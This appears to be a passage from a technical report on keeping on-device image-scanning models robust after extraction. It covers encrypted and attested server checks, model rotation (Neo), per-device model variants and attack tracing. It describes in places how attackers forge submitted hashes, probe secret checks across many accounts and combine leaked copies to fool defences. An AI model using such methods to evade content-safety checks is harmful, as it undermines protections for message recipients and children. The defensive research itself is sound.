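The lookup adds a short delay, which Chrome reduces by remembering recent results. It also finds only sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe. If a page behaves suspiciously, Chrome can send more information directly to Google, including the full address and parts of the page, according to Google's help pages. The relay therefore protects routine lookups but may not protect this additional information.

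This method works less well for pictures. A web address always has the same hash, but in the experiment described earlier, moderate compression changed about 2% of a picture's NeuralHash bits. If the changes were independent, all 32 bits of a four-byte prefix would have a 52% chance (0.98³²) of staying the same, so the phone would look up nearly half of the compressed copies under the wrong prefix. Part of a perceptual hash can also reveal something about what the picture shows.

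### Calculating with encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, the phone encrypts 4 and 5 and sends them to the server. Without decrypting them, the server multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, then adds the results. The phone decrypts the answer and gets 22, but it doesn't receive the server's multipliers.

A similarity score between two pictures is a sum of this kind, with many more numbers. Apple offers a search based on such scores in its Photos app, where Enhanced Visual Search identifies landmarks in users' pictures. Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024), in *Wally*, describe a system from Apple for private searches in large databases:

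1. The server represents each entry in its database as an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content, and sorts similar entries into clusters. It tells every phone where the centre of each cluster lies.
2. The phone computes the embedding of the user's picture, finds the nearest cluster and encrypts the embedding.
3. It sends the encrypted embedding and the cluster's number through an anonymising relay, at a random time within a fixed period. It also sends a few fake queries about random clusters.
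4. The server computes encrypted similarity scores for the entries in the cluster, and the phone decrypts them to find the best match.
5. The phone fetches the information about that match with a second encrypted query, which hides which entry it wants.

The server learns roughly how often all users together asked about each cluster. In the tested configuration, one person's queries could change the probability of anything the server observed by a factor of at most about 1.1, plus an allowance of 1 in 67 million. This guarantee holds only if the relay's operator does not cooperate with the server's operator.

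Telling the server which cluster to search saves it a lot of computation. Tiptoe, an earlier system that hides even the cluster, must search the whole database for every query. With 3.2 million entries, it handled 909 queries per second on 10,000 processor cores and transferred 17.4 MB per query. Wally handled 7 to 29 times as many queries per second and transferred about 0.6 to 2.6 MB for each. Wally needs large batches (500,000 queries in this test) to keep the number of fake queries low. Asi and colleagues propose it for background jobs, such as adding information to a photo library, so it is much less suited to warnings that have to appear immediately.

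Wally's server can read its own database. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter system for checking whether an AI image generator made a picture. It pairs a perceptual hash called DINOHash with homomorphic encryption in which several organisations each hold part of the key. The generators' operators encrypt the hashes of the pictures they produce and store the encrypted hashes in a shared registry. A user's device computes the 96-bit hash of a picture and encrypts each bit separately. Without decrypting anything, the server counts the bits that differ from each stored hash and checks whether any count is below a limit, such as eight bits. The organisations together decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the registry holds a close match.

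Unlike Apple's vouchers, this system tolerates small changes to a picture, but it is very slow. One comparison took 137 milliseconds on a server with 56 virtual processors, and a query against 1,000 hashes took more than 100 seconds. At that speed, the server would need about 38 hours to check one query against a million hashes. The work can be spread over many untrusted machines, since none of them can decrypt the data, but Singhi and colleagues concede that the design may not be practical for large deployments.

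They also claim that forced collisions are impossible in their system because attackers can't read the stored hashes. That claim is too strong because, as with NeuralHash, someone who has a listed picture and a copy of the model can compute the picture's hash.

### Servers that the phone can verify

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI models that are too large for a phone. Homomorphic encryption is impractical at that scale, as the security company Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) explains, so the server has to decrypt the user's data. In PCC, a phone sends data only to servers that can prove which software they are running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

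1. Apple records a cryptographic fingerprint of every software release in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and publishes the software for inspection.
2. When a server starts, its security chip measures the software and signs a statement of the result. This is called attestation.
3. The phone compares the statement with the public log, and encrypts its request so that only servers with approved software can read it.
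4. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The servers have no remote login for Apple's staff and no general-purpose logs. Each request is readable on only a few servers, and the system that chooses those servers doesn't receive the user's identity. An attacker who took over one server would see only a small share of requests and could not single out a particular person's requests. Users have to trust the chips and the software, and hope that competent people inspect what Apple publishes.

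In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia's graphics processors, Intel's processors and Google's own security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, phones will still accept only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rely on security hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple announced that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview. Google has had a similar system, Private AI Compute, since November 2025, according to MacRumors' *Google Announces Its Own Version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025).

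Another attestation failure, found in 2026 by Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, came from a flaw in the way a PCC server checks itself at startup. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that a server Selmanaj had tampered with gave the same attestation as a clean one, so a phone would have trusted both. The attack exposed information about requests but not their contents, and he carried it out in Apple's research environment, not on servers in public use. Apple fixed the flaw and, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), awarded him $150,000.

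Apple built PCC for its AI features, not for checking content. A company that used such a server for content checks would have to publish the software while keeping the model secret. It could do this by publishing the program but only a cryptographic hash of the weights. Researchers could then confirm that the program returns one verdict and stores nothing, but they couldn't tell which pictures the model flags. Because the server deletes the data, reviewers can't look at a flagged picture and engineers can't collect examples of a new attack, unless the program is designed to release some of the flagged items.

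### What each design can calculate and who gets the answer

| Design | What the server can calculate | Who gets the answer | What could defeat the privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's vouchers | Exact matches with a list | The company, above a threshold | Extra hashes on the list |
| Relayed partial hashes | Exact matches with a list | The device | The relay and the server sharing records |
| Wally | Similarity to entries in a database | The device | The relay and the server sharing records, which would reveal clusters but not pictures |
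| DINOHash with encryption | Close matches with a list | The device, once the key holders decrypt it | Enough key holders working together |
| Attested server | Any model that fits on the server | Usually the device | A flaw in the chips or software |

Only the attested server can practically run a full second model, such as a large image classifier. A small model can run on encrypted data. The calculation behind Wally's scores could also apply a secret linear classifier to features that the phone computes and encrypts. However, if those features came from the extracted local model, the classifier would probably be as easy to fool as a secret hash that reuses NeuralHash's features.

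Which side learns the result affects security as well as privacy. Bellare points out in *Alternative Security Proof of Apple PSI System* that the client learns the result in most private set intersection protocols, but Apple needed it on its server. Keeping the result from the phone prevents a device owner from working out what is on the list by testing pictures. It also means that vouchers can't trigger a blur or a warning on the phone.

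If the server returns its answer to the device, an attacker can test altered pictures against the secret check. Similarity scores help the attacker more than a yes or no, because they show whether each change helped. The relay makes this worse because the server can't link thousands of queries to one person. PCC authorises requests with single-use credentials that don't identify the user, and a company could issue each account a limited number of these. At 100 a day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries would take 100 days with one account, but only one day with 100 accounts.

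### The device still supplies the input

All of these designs protect honest users from the server, but none ensures that the device submits the right content. A device owner can patch the software to send the hash of a holiday photo instead of that of the picture he wants to hide, just as he can forge a local verdict. Server attestation doesn't prevent this, because it only lets the phone verify the server.

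Bhowmick and colleagues do not require their protocol to give a correct result if a phone deviates from it, since the phone's owner can always withhold photos. They expect mechanisms outside the protocol to detect someone who sends false matches. Privacy makes withheld content harder to notice, because a server that can't see the original picture has nothing to compare the submission with.

Singhi and colleagues sketch a partial remedy in an alternative version of their system. The device attaches a cryptographic proof that it computed the submitted hash correctly from some image, without revealing the image. This would stop a device owner from inventing a hash, but he could still submit a valid proof for the holiday photo. An outside sender can't do this, because the recipient's unmodified phone submits the picture it received.

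## Replacing the deployed model on a schedule

None of these server checks changes the model on the phone, so an attacker who has extracted it can keep using his copy. The company can respond with rotation, shipping a new version on a schedule or after it learns of a leak. Rotation is less effective than changing a stolen password, which makes the old one useless at once. An adversarial example built on the old model often works on the new one too, because both models learned the same task.

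### How much a new version can help

Suppose each version stays in use for L days and someone extracts it after w days. Until then, attackers have to rely on pictures built on older versions, which succeed at a rate t. Afterwards they can use the new weights and succeed at a higher rate, a. If they make the same number of attempts every day, their average success rate is:

average = (w/L) × t + (1 − w/L) × a

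Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, measured both rates on image classifiers. Attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on versions whose weights the attacker held, and 86.6% of the time on the next version. With monthly releases that someone extracts after two days, the average is:

(2/30) × 86.6% + (28/30) × 97.2% = 96.5%

The company would retrain and ship twelve models a year to lower the attackers' success rate from 97.2% to 96.5%. Attackers would succeed 86.6% of the time even against a version that nobody ever extracted. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two days are an assumption and the researchers tested models meant for servers, not phones.

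A company can rarely measure w, since an attacker who copies a model from his own phone leaves no trace on its servers. The NeuralHash case suggests that w varies widely. After Apple replaced the model files on Macs around the end of 2023, about two years passed without a published extraction, but few people had a reason to try because Apple had cancelled its scanning plan. An attacker with a working extraction tool may only need to run it again on the new version. The company can slow him down by changing how it protects the file whenever it changes the weights.

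### How Neo recognises attacks built on a leaked version

Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo for companies whose server models leak. It accepts that many old attacks will transfer to the new version and tries to recognise them when they arrive:

1. The company trains several versions on the same pictures. To each version's training data it adds different unrelated pictures, known as hidden data, under the existing labels. For example, one version of an object classifier might learn to label stop signs as aeroplanes, and another to label them as ships.
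2. When a version leaks, the company retires it and deploys another one together with a filter.
3. The filter runs each incoming picture through the current version and all the leaked ones. It flags the picture if a leaked version fits it suspiciously better than the current one does.

The experiments used artificial faces from an image generator as the hidden data, with a different group of faces for each label. The versions agreed on ordinary pictures, and their accuracy stayed within one percentage point of a normal model's. They differed more on unusual inputs, including adversarial examples.

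The filter measures fit by the loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to a label. A confident model has a loss close to 0. For each picture x, the filter takes the label y that the current version outputs and computes:

Δ(x) = the largest value, over all leaked versions, of [loss of the current version on y − loss of the leaked version on y]

An attacker adjusts his picture until the leaked version is almost certain of the label he wants. The current version may give the same label, but usually with less confidence. These probabilities are invented to show how the filter responds:

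| Picture | Current version's probability | Leaked version's probability | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02 |
| Attack built on the leaked version | 0.30 | 0.99 | 1.20 − 0.01 = 1.19 |
| Attack built on the current version | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.01 − 1.20 = −1.19 |

A filter that flags values of 0.5 or more would stop the attack built on the leaked version but let through the one built on the current version, which matters for phones.

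The company sets the threshold by running the filter on ordinary pictures. If it accepts a false positive rate of 5%, it chooses the value that 5% of those pictures exceed. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, ordinary pictures had values around 0 and below 0.5, while attacks built on one leaked version reached about 1.62.

Shan and colleagues also give a simplified proof. They treat each model's output near the attacked picture as a straight line, and measure loss as the squared distance between that output and the attacker's target. If the leaked version misses the target by u and the two lines are a distance D apart, the current version misses by u − D. The difference in loss is then:

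(u − D)² − u² = D² − 2uD

Suppose the attacker has brought u to within 0.1 of zero. If D is 0.4, the difference is between 0.08 and 0.24, so a filter with a threshold below 0.08 can detect every such attack. If D is 0.1, the difference is between −0.01 and 0.03, and the filter can't tell some attacks from ordinary pictures. The versions therefore need to differ enough for the filter to work, and if they differ a lot, the attack doesn't transfer at all. Real networks aren't linear, so the proof explains the idea but doesn't guarantee the result for them.

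### What Neo achieved after repeated leaks

Shan and colleagues tested Neo on four tasks with projected gradient descent and two other white-box attacks, CW and EAD. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and at least 98.9% at 1%.

An attacker who holds several leaked versions of the model can make one image that fools all of them. Such an image fits each version less closely, which makes it harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the typical Δ fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, and the filter's detection rate dropped to 81%.

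The researchers counted a leak as survived if attacks on the next version succeeded no more than 20% of the time. At a false positive rate of 5%, Neo survived these numbers of leaks on average:

| Task | Projected gradient descent | CW | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin cancer (7 types) | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces (1,283 people) | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
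| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

Neo did better against CW and EAD, which are usually the stronger attacks, because these attacks fit the leaked versions more closely. For the same reason, Neo withstood more leaks when the attacker changed the images more.

A false positive rate of 5% is very high for a content check, since a service that carries a billion pictures a day would treat 50 million ordinary ones as attacks. With no false positives on the test pictures, Neo survived about four leaks.

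Each leak also makes the filter slower, because it must run one more model. On a desktop graphics card, classifying one ImageNet picture took 13 milliseconds before any leak and 91 milliseconds after seven leaks. A phone would need more time and would also have to store all the retired versions.

Shan and colleagues tried seven adaptive attacks, giving the attacker 10% of the original training data and full knowledge of how Neo works. In some of them, the attacker made images that fit the leaked versions less closely, for example by randomly resizing or padding them at each step. This reduced the number of leaks Neo survived by at most about one, because the images also transferred less well. One variant aimed for the exact loss difference that the filter allows. Fewer than 36% of its images transferred, and 37% of those passed the filter.

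In other attacks, the attacker modified the leaked models to imitate the unknown current version. In the most damaging one, he tried to erase the hidden data's influence and then trained the models on new hidden data. This reduced the number of leaks the defense survived on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4.

These results are encouraging, but Neo's designers devised all seven attacks and expect that better ones are possible. Several of the designers had earlier proposed a honeypot defence, which tries to lure attackers into producing recognisable patterns, and another researcher later partly broke it. The test results are therefore an estimate of what Neo can withstand, not a lower limit.

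Trying to train models so that attacks don't transfer between them at all worked much worse. Shan and colleagues adapted TRS, which makes the models' gradients point in different directions, and a method that trains each model on attacks built against the others. They deployed the resulting models one at a time. On average, neither method lasted through two leaks, even when the researchers also varied the architecture. Models that perform the same task well tend to learn similar boundaries between categories, so they have similar weaknesses.

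### Choosing versions with fewer shared weaknesses

Neo picks its hidden data at random. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), including several of Neo's researchers, chose the data deliberately in a follow-up, *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*. They trained 50 candidate versions, attacked each one using all the versions that had already leaked, and deployed the candidate on which the attack worked least often.

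In a sequence of eight versions, attacks that were built on one leaked version and worked against it transferred to a later version 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on skin cancer and 2% on faces. These rates are far below Neo's 86.6%, but the experiments used different models and attack settings, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the improvement.

The exposure formula shows how much lower transfer could help. The table keeps the 97.2% success rate for extracted versions and compares the two transfer rates:

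| Release schedule | Average success if 86.6% transfer | Average success if 19% transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, extracted after 2 days | 96.5% | 92.0% |
| Weekly, extracted after 2 days | 94.2% | 74.9% |
| Monthly, extracted after 20 days | 90.1% | 45.1% |
| Never extracted | 86.6% | 19.0% |

Replacing the deployed model on a schedule helps little unless old attacks rarely work on the new version and attackers are slow to extract each version.

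The protection also weakens as more versions leak. In the follow-up, an attacker who combined the seven earlier versions succeeded against the eighth CIFAR-10 version 75.2% of the time. Adding Neo's filter reduced this to 22.5%, still slightly above the 20% limit that Shan and colleagues used. Versions with randomly chosen hidden data did worse. The follow-up may have set the filter differently, but its results are a reason to doubt that Neo would always withstand seven leaks on this task.

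Ding and colleagues explain the decline with a simple linear classifier. Two versions can have decision boundaries that tilt in opposite directions, so no attack works on both. A third version has to tilt the same way as one of them, so it shares some of that version's weaknesses. In their example, the upper bound on attack transfer rises from zero for two versions to about 0.4 for eight.

Simply retraining the model doesn't produce enough variety. The follow-up also tested versions retrained with new random starting weights and a new order for the training pictures. Attacks transferred more readily between those versions than between versions with chosen hidden data. However, training 50 candidates took 4.6 hours per pass through the skin cancer data, compared with about three minutes for a single ordinary model. The computation required kept the researchers from testing the method on ImageNet.

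### Cheaper replacements and new weaknesses

A company may not have to replace all of a leaked model. In *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*, Shin, Yun and Bae leave the original weights unchanged and insert a small trainable module after the first layer. The module is meant to remove an attack's effect before it spreads through the rest of the network. Training it takes only 5% of the original training data. On CIFAR-10, the repaired model classified 84.8% of attacked pictures and 90.4% of ordinary ones correctly. After another leak, the company can reset the module and train it again.

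A small module would also be a smaller download for phones. But Shin and colleagues designed it mainly to defend against an attacker who has the old model but not the repaired one, so developers would still need to keep the repaired model secret.

Any replacement can also introduce weaknesses that the old model didn't have. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) compared image classifiers with successors that were more robust overall. They attacked each model separately and still found pictures on which the old model had resisted every attack they tried but the new one failed.

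Suppose the old model resists attacks on 5,000 of 10,000 pictures and the new one resists attacks on 5,600. If 4% of all the pictures are newly vulnerable, the update protects 1,000 pictures that were vulnerable but exposes 400 that were safe. That is a net gain of 600, but an attacker can concentrate on the 400.

To reduce such losses, Angioni and colleagues train the new model to behave like the old one wherever the old one resisted attacks. This suits a routine update but works against replacing a leaked model, because attacks built on the old model probably transfer more easily to a new one that resembles it. A designer should measure both lost robustness and attack transfer before shipping a new version.

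### Why Neo doesn't work on phones

Neo's protection assumes that attackers don't have the current version. They may hold every retired version and filter, but they can only send a limited number of queries to the current one. Neo also assumes that the company notices each leak, which is plausible for a server that records who accesses its files. Both assumptions fail when a company ships the current version to phones.

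An attacker with the shipped version can build his picture directly on it. In the experiments, attacks with this access succeeded 97.2% of the time. Shipping the filter too would not help much, because it only flags pictures that fit an older version better than the current one. A picture built on the current version fits that version better, so it passes (see the last row of the probability table). If the filter did flag it, the attacker could see this on his own phone and adjust the picture before sending it.

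Neo could be more useful on a server. The phone would run a version that the company treats as leaked from the start, and the server would keep the current version and the filter. When the phone flagged a picture, the server would classify it again and check whether it fitted the shipped version suspiciously well.

This is a form of the secret check described earlier, and the fewer forced false alarms it confirms, the more useful it is against them. If Neo's transfer rate applied, a second version of the same classifier would confirm about 87% of them, so it would be a poor choice without the filter. If the filter then caught 99.3% of those, about 0.6% of all forced false alarms would remain. At the same setting, the filter would also reject about 5% of the genuine cases that the phone had flagged.

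Because the arrangement checks only flagged pictures, it does not help with evasion. It also needs the pictures themselves, so a company that wants to protect privacy would have to run all the versions on a server whose software the phone can verify. Neo compares label probabilities, which a perceptual hash doesn't produce, so it would need a different test for NeuralHash.

### Secret versions and public inspection

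Apple's promises about its planned child-safety features conflict with this kind of rotation. Apple said the nudity classifier, NeuralHash, the match threshold and the encrypted list would all ship inside the signed operating system. It would never update any of them separately, and it would give users worldwide the same copy. For every version of the system, Apple also planned to publish the threshold and a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, and users could compare both with the values on their own devices.

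These promises protect users from Apple and from governments that might pressure it. If Apple could replace the model silently, it could send one person a version that looked for something else.

Apple could still have shipped a new NeuralHash with each system update. But researchers and attackers would have received it on the same day, and attackers could have extracted the model using the same access that lets researchers inspect it. Releasing versions more often wouldn't solve this and would leave researchers less time to examine each one.

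A company that rotates secret versions on its server could publish a cryptographic hash of each version, as suggested earlier for a secret check, and release the version itself after retiring it. Researchers could then examine it for bias or unexpected targets. They would find any abuse late, but the company couldn't hide it indefinitely.

Each release also gives attackers another old version. A company that released one every month would use up Neo's seven to ten leaks in less than a year. It could instead let auditors examine old versions privately, which would preserve more of the protection but require the public to trust the auditors.

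When users have reason to fear an on-device check, the ability to inspect the shipped model is probably worth more than the small gain from rotating it. The company can keep the phone's model stable and open to inspection, and rotate only the server check that confirms the model's findings.

### Devices that update late

A new version protects only the devices that have installed it. Suppose attackers can't extract the new version and 19% of old attacks transfer to it. If 60% of recipients have updated, the average success rate is:

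0.6 × 19% + 0.4 × 97.2% = 50.3%

An outside sender may not know which of two versions a recipient has, but if he has extracted both, he can build one picture to fool both. When Ding and colleagues built attacks on several leaked versions at once, 90% of the resulting pictures worked on all of those versions. Keeping a mix of versions in use therefore gives little protection once attackers have them all.

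Tying the model to the operating system lengthens the delay, since some people postpone updates and some phones can't install the newest version. A company that distributes the model separately can reach more devices quickly, but it can't promise, as Apple does, that the model changes only with the operating system.

Device owners can also refuse updates. A server could reject results from old versions, but this would exclude honest users with old phones, and an attacker who can forge a result can usually forge the version number too. For an age check, replacing the face model on a schedule therefore adds almost no protection.

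### The cost of changing a perceptual hash

When a company replaces a classifier, it can start using the new one as soon as the device has it. A new perceptual hash, such as a replacement for Apple's second hash, can't be used until someone has recomputed the whole list. The computing itself is quick, since a list of a million pictures would take less than three hours at 100 pictures a second.

Most of the effort in replacing the model goes into coordinating the child-safety organisations that hold the pictures. Apple planned to require every hash to come from at least two of them, so one slow organisation could hold up the list. If one had recomputed hashes for 90% of the pictures they share and the other for 80%, and the gaps were unrelated, only 72% would appear in both submissions. Apple would then have to encrypt the new list, publish its fingerprint, let auditors check it and ship it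 in a system update.

During the changeover, the company could accept matches under either hash to avoid missing listed pictures, but attackers could then keep using forced collisions built for the old hash.

Rotation sets back an attacker who has a listed hash but not the picture behind it, because he can't convert the old hash into a new one. An attacker who has the picture can simply run the new model on it. Forced collisions might also still work after a change of hash less often than Neo's attacks worked on a new version, since all 96 bits have to match again. Neo's experiments used classifiers, so they don't measure the difference.

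A replacement for NeuralHash could also make more mistakes or make them on different pictures. Apple would have to repeat its error tests, and possibly change the threshold of 30 matches, before it could make the same promise about wrongly flagged accounts.

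## Giving each device a different model

Rotation gives every phone the new model at about the same time, so attackers get it too. A company could instead give each phone different weights. An outside sender who extracts the model from his own phone would then still lack the recipient's, and has to hope that a picture altered to fool his model will also fool the recipient's. This makes no difference to a device owner, who already has the copy he wants to fool. Giving phones different weights is a moving-target defence, which varies the model an attacker faces over time or between devices.

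The benefit depends on how well attacks transfer between phones. If they transferred as readily as they do between Neo's versions, the sender would succeed almost as often as before, however many variants the company made. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tested several designs and reported much lower transfer.

### New models made on the device

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, designed a defence for systems such as the cameras in cars, which an attacker might fool with stickers on road signs. They call it fork moving-target defence. The car arrives with a factory model, which attackers can extract, and makes its own models from it:

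1. The car copies the factory model and adds a random amount to every weight. If the weights in a layer range from −0.5 to 0.8 and the intensity is 0.2, each amount is between −0.1 and 0.16.
2. It retrains the copy on stored training pictures until the accuracy stops improving.
3. It repeats this to make, for example, 20 "fork" models.
4. It runs the fork models on each new picture and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an attack.
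5. It then accepts the majority's answer or asks the driver.

The researchers tested recognition of handwritten digits, the objects in CIFAR-10, and 43 types of German traffic sign. Every attack they built on the factory model fooled that model. On a single new model with the same architecture, the attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time for digits, 17.3% for CIFAR-10 and 7.2% for traffic signs. With 20 fork models, more than 90% of attacks caused the models to disagree, compared with about half with three models. In the best settings, the majority of models gave the right answer for 98% of attacked CIFAR-10 and traffic sign images.

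Fork models also disagree about ordinary pictures. When the system treated any disagreement as an attack, it raised false alarms on more than 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. For traffic signs, a setting with 4% false alarms defeated nearly all attacks, assuming the driver always answered correctly. A phone could ask a server instead of a driver, but a 4% false alarm rate would cause far too many uploads for a large messaging service.

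Retraining 20 traffic-sign models took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with a graphics processor. To save time when making predictions, the system can start with three randomly chosen models and add others until enough agree. This used an average of 3.1 to 8.4 models, depending on how much agreement the system required, and took 20% to 50% as long as running all 20.

Retraining would be difficult for a content check because each phone would need the training pictures. A company can't send everyone thousands of pictures of graphic injuries, and sending abuse material would be illegal.

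The test was also easier on the defense than a real attack might be. Song and colleagues assume that attackers can get the training pictures and know the procedure. Such attackers could make 20 fork models themselves and alter a picture until it fooled all of them, but the researchers built their attacks only on the factory model. They also used the smallest changes that worked, although they found that larger ones transferred more often.

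Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) show in *Sitatapatra* that whether an attack built on one model also fools another depends heavily on the attack. They trained two ordinary CIFAR-10 models that differed only in their starting weights. DeepFool, an attack that stops just past the nearest decision boundary, cut the accuracy of the model it was built on to 1%, but the other model still classified 88% of the pictures correctly. With the CW attack, the other model got only 15% right. The CW changes were about 60 times as large and probably visible, but a sender may accept that if the recipient can still recognise the picture.

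### Choosing a model by game theory

Qian, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *EI-MTD*, object that retraining altered copies of one model doesn't guarantee enough variety. Their system is for edge devices, which process data close to where it is collected, and it trains the models to differ:

1. A server trains a large image classifier on pictures altered to fool it.
2. It distils this classifier into six small models, which means training them to reproduce the large one's probabilities. A penalty keeps the models' gradients from pointing in similar directions.
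3. Each device receives one small model.
4. When a user submits a picture, the device sends it to a controller. The controller picks one of the six models at random, with set probabilities, and forwards the picture to the device that holds it.

The penalty uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. In the first section's example, the attack on the model with gradient (5, −2) also worked on the model with gradient (4, −3), where the similarity is 0.97. It failed on the model with gradient (5, 3), where the similarity is 0.61.

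The controller gets its probabilities from a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before replying. Here the defender announces how often it will use each model, and the attacker then chooses which model to build his attack on. This table gives the measured success rates of projected gradient descent for two of the small models:

| | Attack built on MobileNetV2 | Attack built on ShuffleNetV2 |
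|---|---|---|
| Defender uses MobileNetV2 | 74.1% | 46.6% |
| Defender uses ShuffleNetV2 | 49.8% | 81.4% |

A defender who always uses MobileNetV2 faces a success rate of 74.1%, and one who always uses ShuffleNetV2 faces 81.4%. If the defender uses MobileNetV2 with probability p, the attacker's two options succeed at these rates:

attack built on MobileNetV2 = 74.1p + 49.8(1 − p)

attack built on ShuffleNetV2 = 46.6p + 81.4(1 − p)

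The attacker picks the option with the higher success rate, so the defender does best by making the two rates equal. This happens at p = 0.53, where both options succeed 62.8% of the time.

In the full game, which is Bayesian, the defender doesn't know whether a user is honest or an attacker and has to estimate how common attackers are. MobileNetV2 classifies 68.9% of ordinary pictures correctly and ShuffleNetV2 66.4%, so honest users lose some accuracy when the defender uses ShuffleNetV2. With these two models, the defender should always use MobileNetV2 if fewer than about 9.5% of pictures are attacks. A messaging service would probably have far fewer, so the best strategy in this game would be to give every device MobileNetV2, unless the designer counted a successful attack as worse than an ordinary mistake.

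With all six models and only attackers, the probabilities ranged from 9% to 31%. When applied to the measured rates, these probabilities limit the attacker's best option to about 59%, compared with 69% against the best single model. Qian and colleagues report a larger advantage in their tests, of about 15 percentage points.

A more basic problem is that the design sends private pictures from the phone to someone else's device. Storing all six models on every phone would avoid this, but anyone who extracted the models from one phone would then have all six.

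### Different copies for different buyers

*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) considers a buyer who develops an attack on his own copy of a model and uses it against another buyer. An outside sender can attack a recipient in the same way.

The simplest defence is to train every copy separately, with different random choices. Another method, which needs less computation, adds a small component called an attractor to one trained model. The attractor compares each picture with secret patterns and adjusts the model's scores according to how closely the picture matches them. This creates steep rises and dips in the scores, in different places for each copy. An attack on one copy tends to end up in a nearby dip that other copies don't have.

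The table shows how often successful attacks on one copy also worked on another. HopSkipJump and GeoDA are black-box attacks that need only the model's final answers.

| Task and attack | Separate training | Attractors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 5.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, GeoDA | 27.0% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Traffic signs, HopSkipJump | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Traffic signs, GeoDA | 7.8% | 8.4% | 2.3% |

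These results assume that buyers can query their copies but can't read the weights, for example because tamper-resistant hardware protects them. An attacker who has extracted a copy could remove the attractor and attack the original model, which all the copies share. *Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023), a follow-up, states that an attack on the original model's weak spots should work on every copy. If the company had also trained each copy separately, the copies would still differ after the attractor was removed.

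### Tracing an attack to its source

If copies differ, an altered picture may carry traces of the copy the attacker used. Shumailov and colleagues' system, Sitatapatra, gives each model a secret key, which is a rule about the values inside the network. One key requires 2x² + 3x + 5 to stay below 6, where x is a value that a layer passes on. Since x is never negative, this rule keeps it between 0 and about 0.28. Another key allows values up to about 10.9. Each model is trained to follow its rule on ordinary pictures. A picture that breaks the rule sets off an alarm, and a picture altered using a model with a different key is more likely to break it.

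The system increases computation by 0.6% to 7.5%. On the largest network tested, it detected more than 95% of CW attacks. It did much worse against projected gradient descent with small changes, where the model classified only 61% of pictures correctly and the detector flagged about 0.3%. When two keys differed in only one number, attacks transferred almost fully in one direction.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a program to trace attacks by identifying which of four keys the attacker had used. For the two most distinctive keys, it was correct about 90% of the time when all the attacks used one simple method. When the attacks used three methods, it recognised fewer than 30% of those made under these two keys.

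Later work made tracing the main aim. *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* (Fang et al., 2023) puts a different tracer in each copy and compares the tracers' outputs on the altered picture to find the likely source. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min et al., 2023) marks the copies with random masks for the same purpose.

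Tracing can deter a business customer who has signed a contract, but it is less useful against someone with a second-hand phone and an anonymous account. The company would also need a record of which phone has which copy, and would have to see the altered picture, which a private messaging service normally can't do.

### An attacker who collects many copies

An attacker can buy several devices and look for a change to the input that fools all their models. Suppose every copy's score includes x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are features of the input. Copy A adds 3(x₁ − x₂) and copy B subtracts 3(x₁ − x₂), so A computes 4x₁ − 2x₂ and B computes −2x₁ + 4x₂. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 and raising x₂ by 0.1 reduces A's score by 0.6 but increases B's by 0.6. If the attacker averages the two copies, the added terms cancel and leave x₁ + x₂, so he lowers both features by 0.1. This reduces the score by 0.2 on A,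 B and any other copy that adds a multiple of x₁ − x₂. Real copies differ in many more directions, so the attacker needs to average more copies.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on their own defence in 2021, assuming the attackers had recovered the weights. They attacked the average of several copies and kept only the pictures that fooled every copy. The more copies they combined, the more often these pictures fooled a new copy. The follow-up describes the increase as linear and predicts that success will reach 100% with enough copies.

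The follow-up therefore varies the attractor's strength, making it strong when the original model is nearly undecided or very confident, and weak in between. The same attack's success rate then levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. A second attack could combine at most ten copies, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether its success rate was levelling off or still rising slowly. The design works partly by making the attacker's search loop, which hides the model's mistakes without removing them. An attacker who strips out the attractor avoids the looping.

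Neither Song and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested an attack that used several of their models at once. The closest comparison comes from Ding and colleagues, who studied successive versions of a model and fooled a new version far more often by combining seven old ones than by using one.

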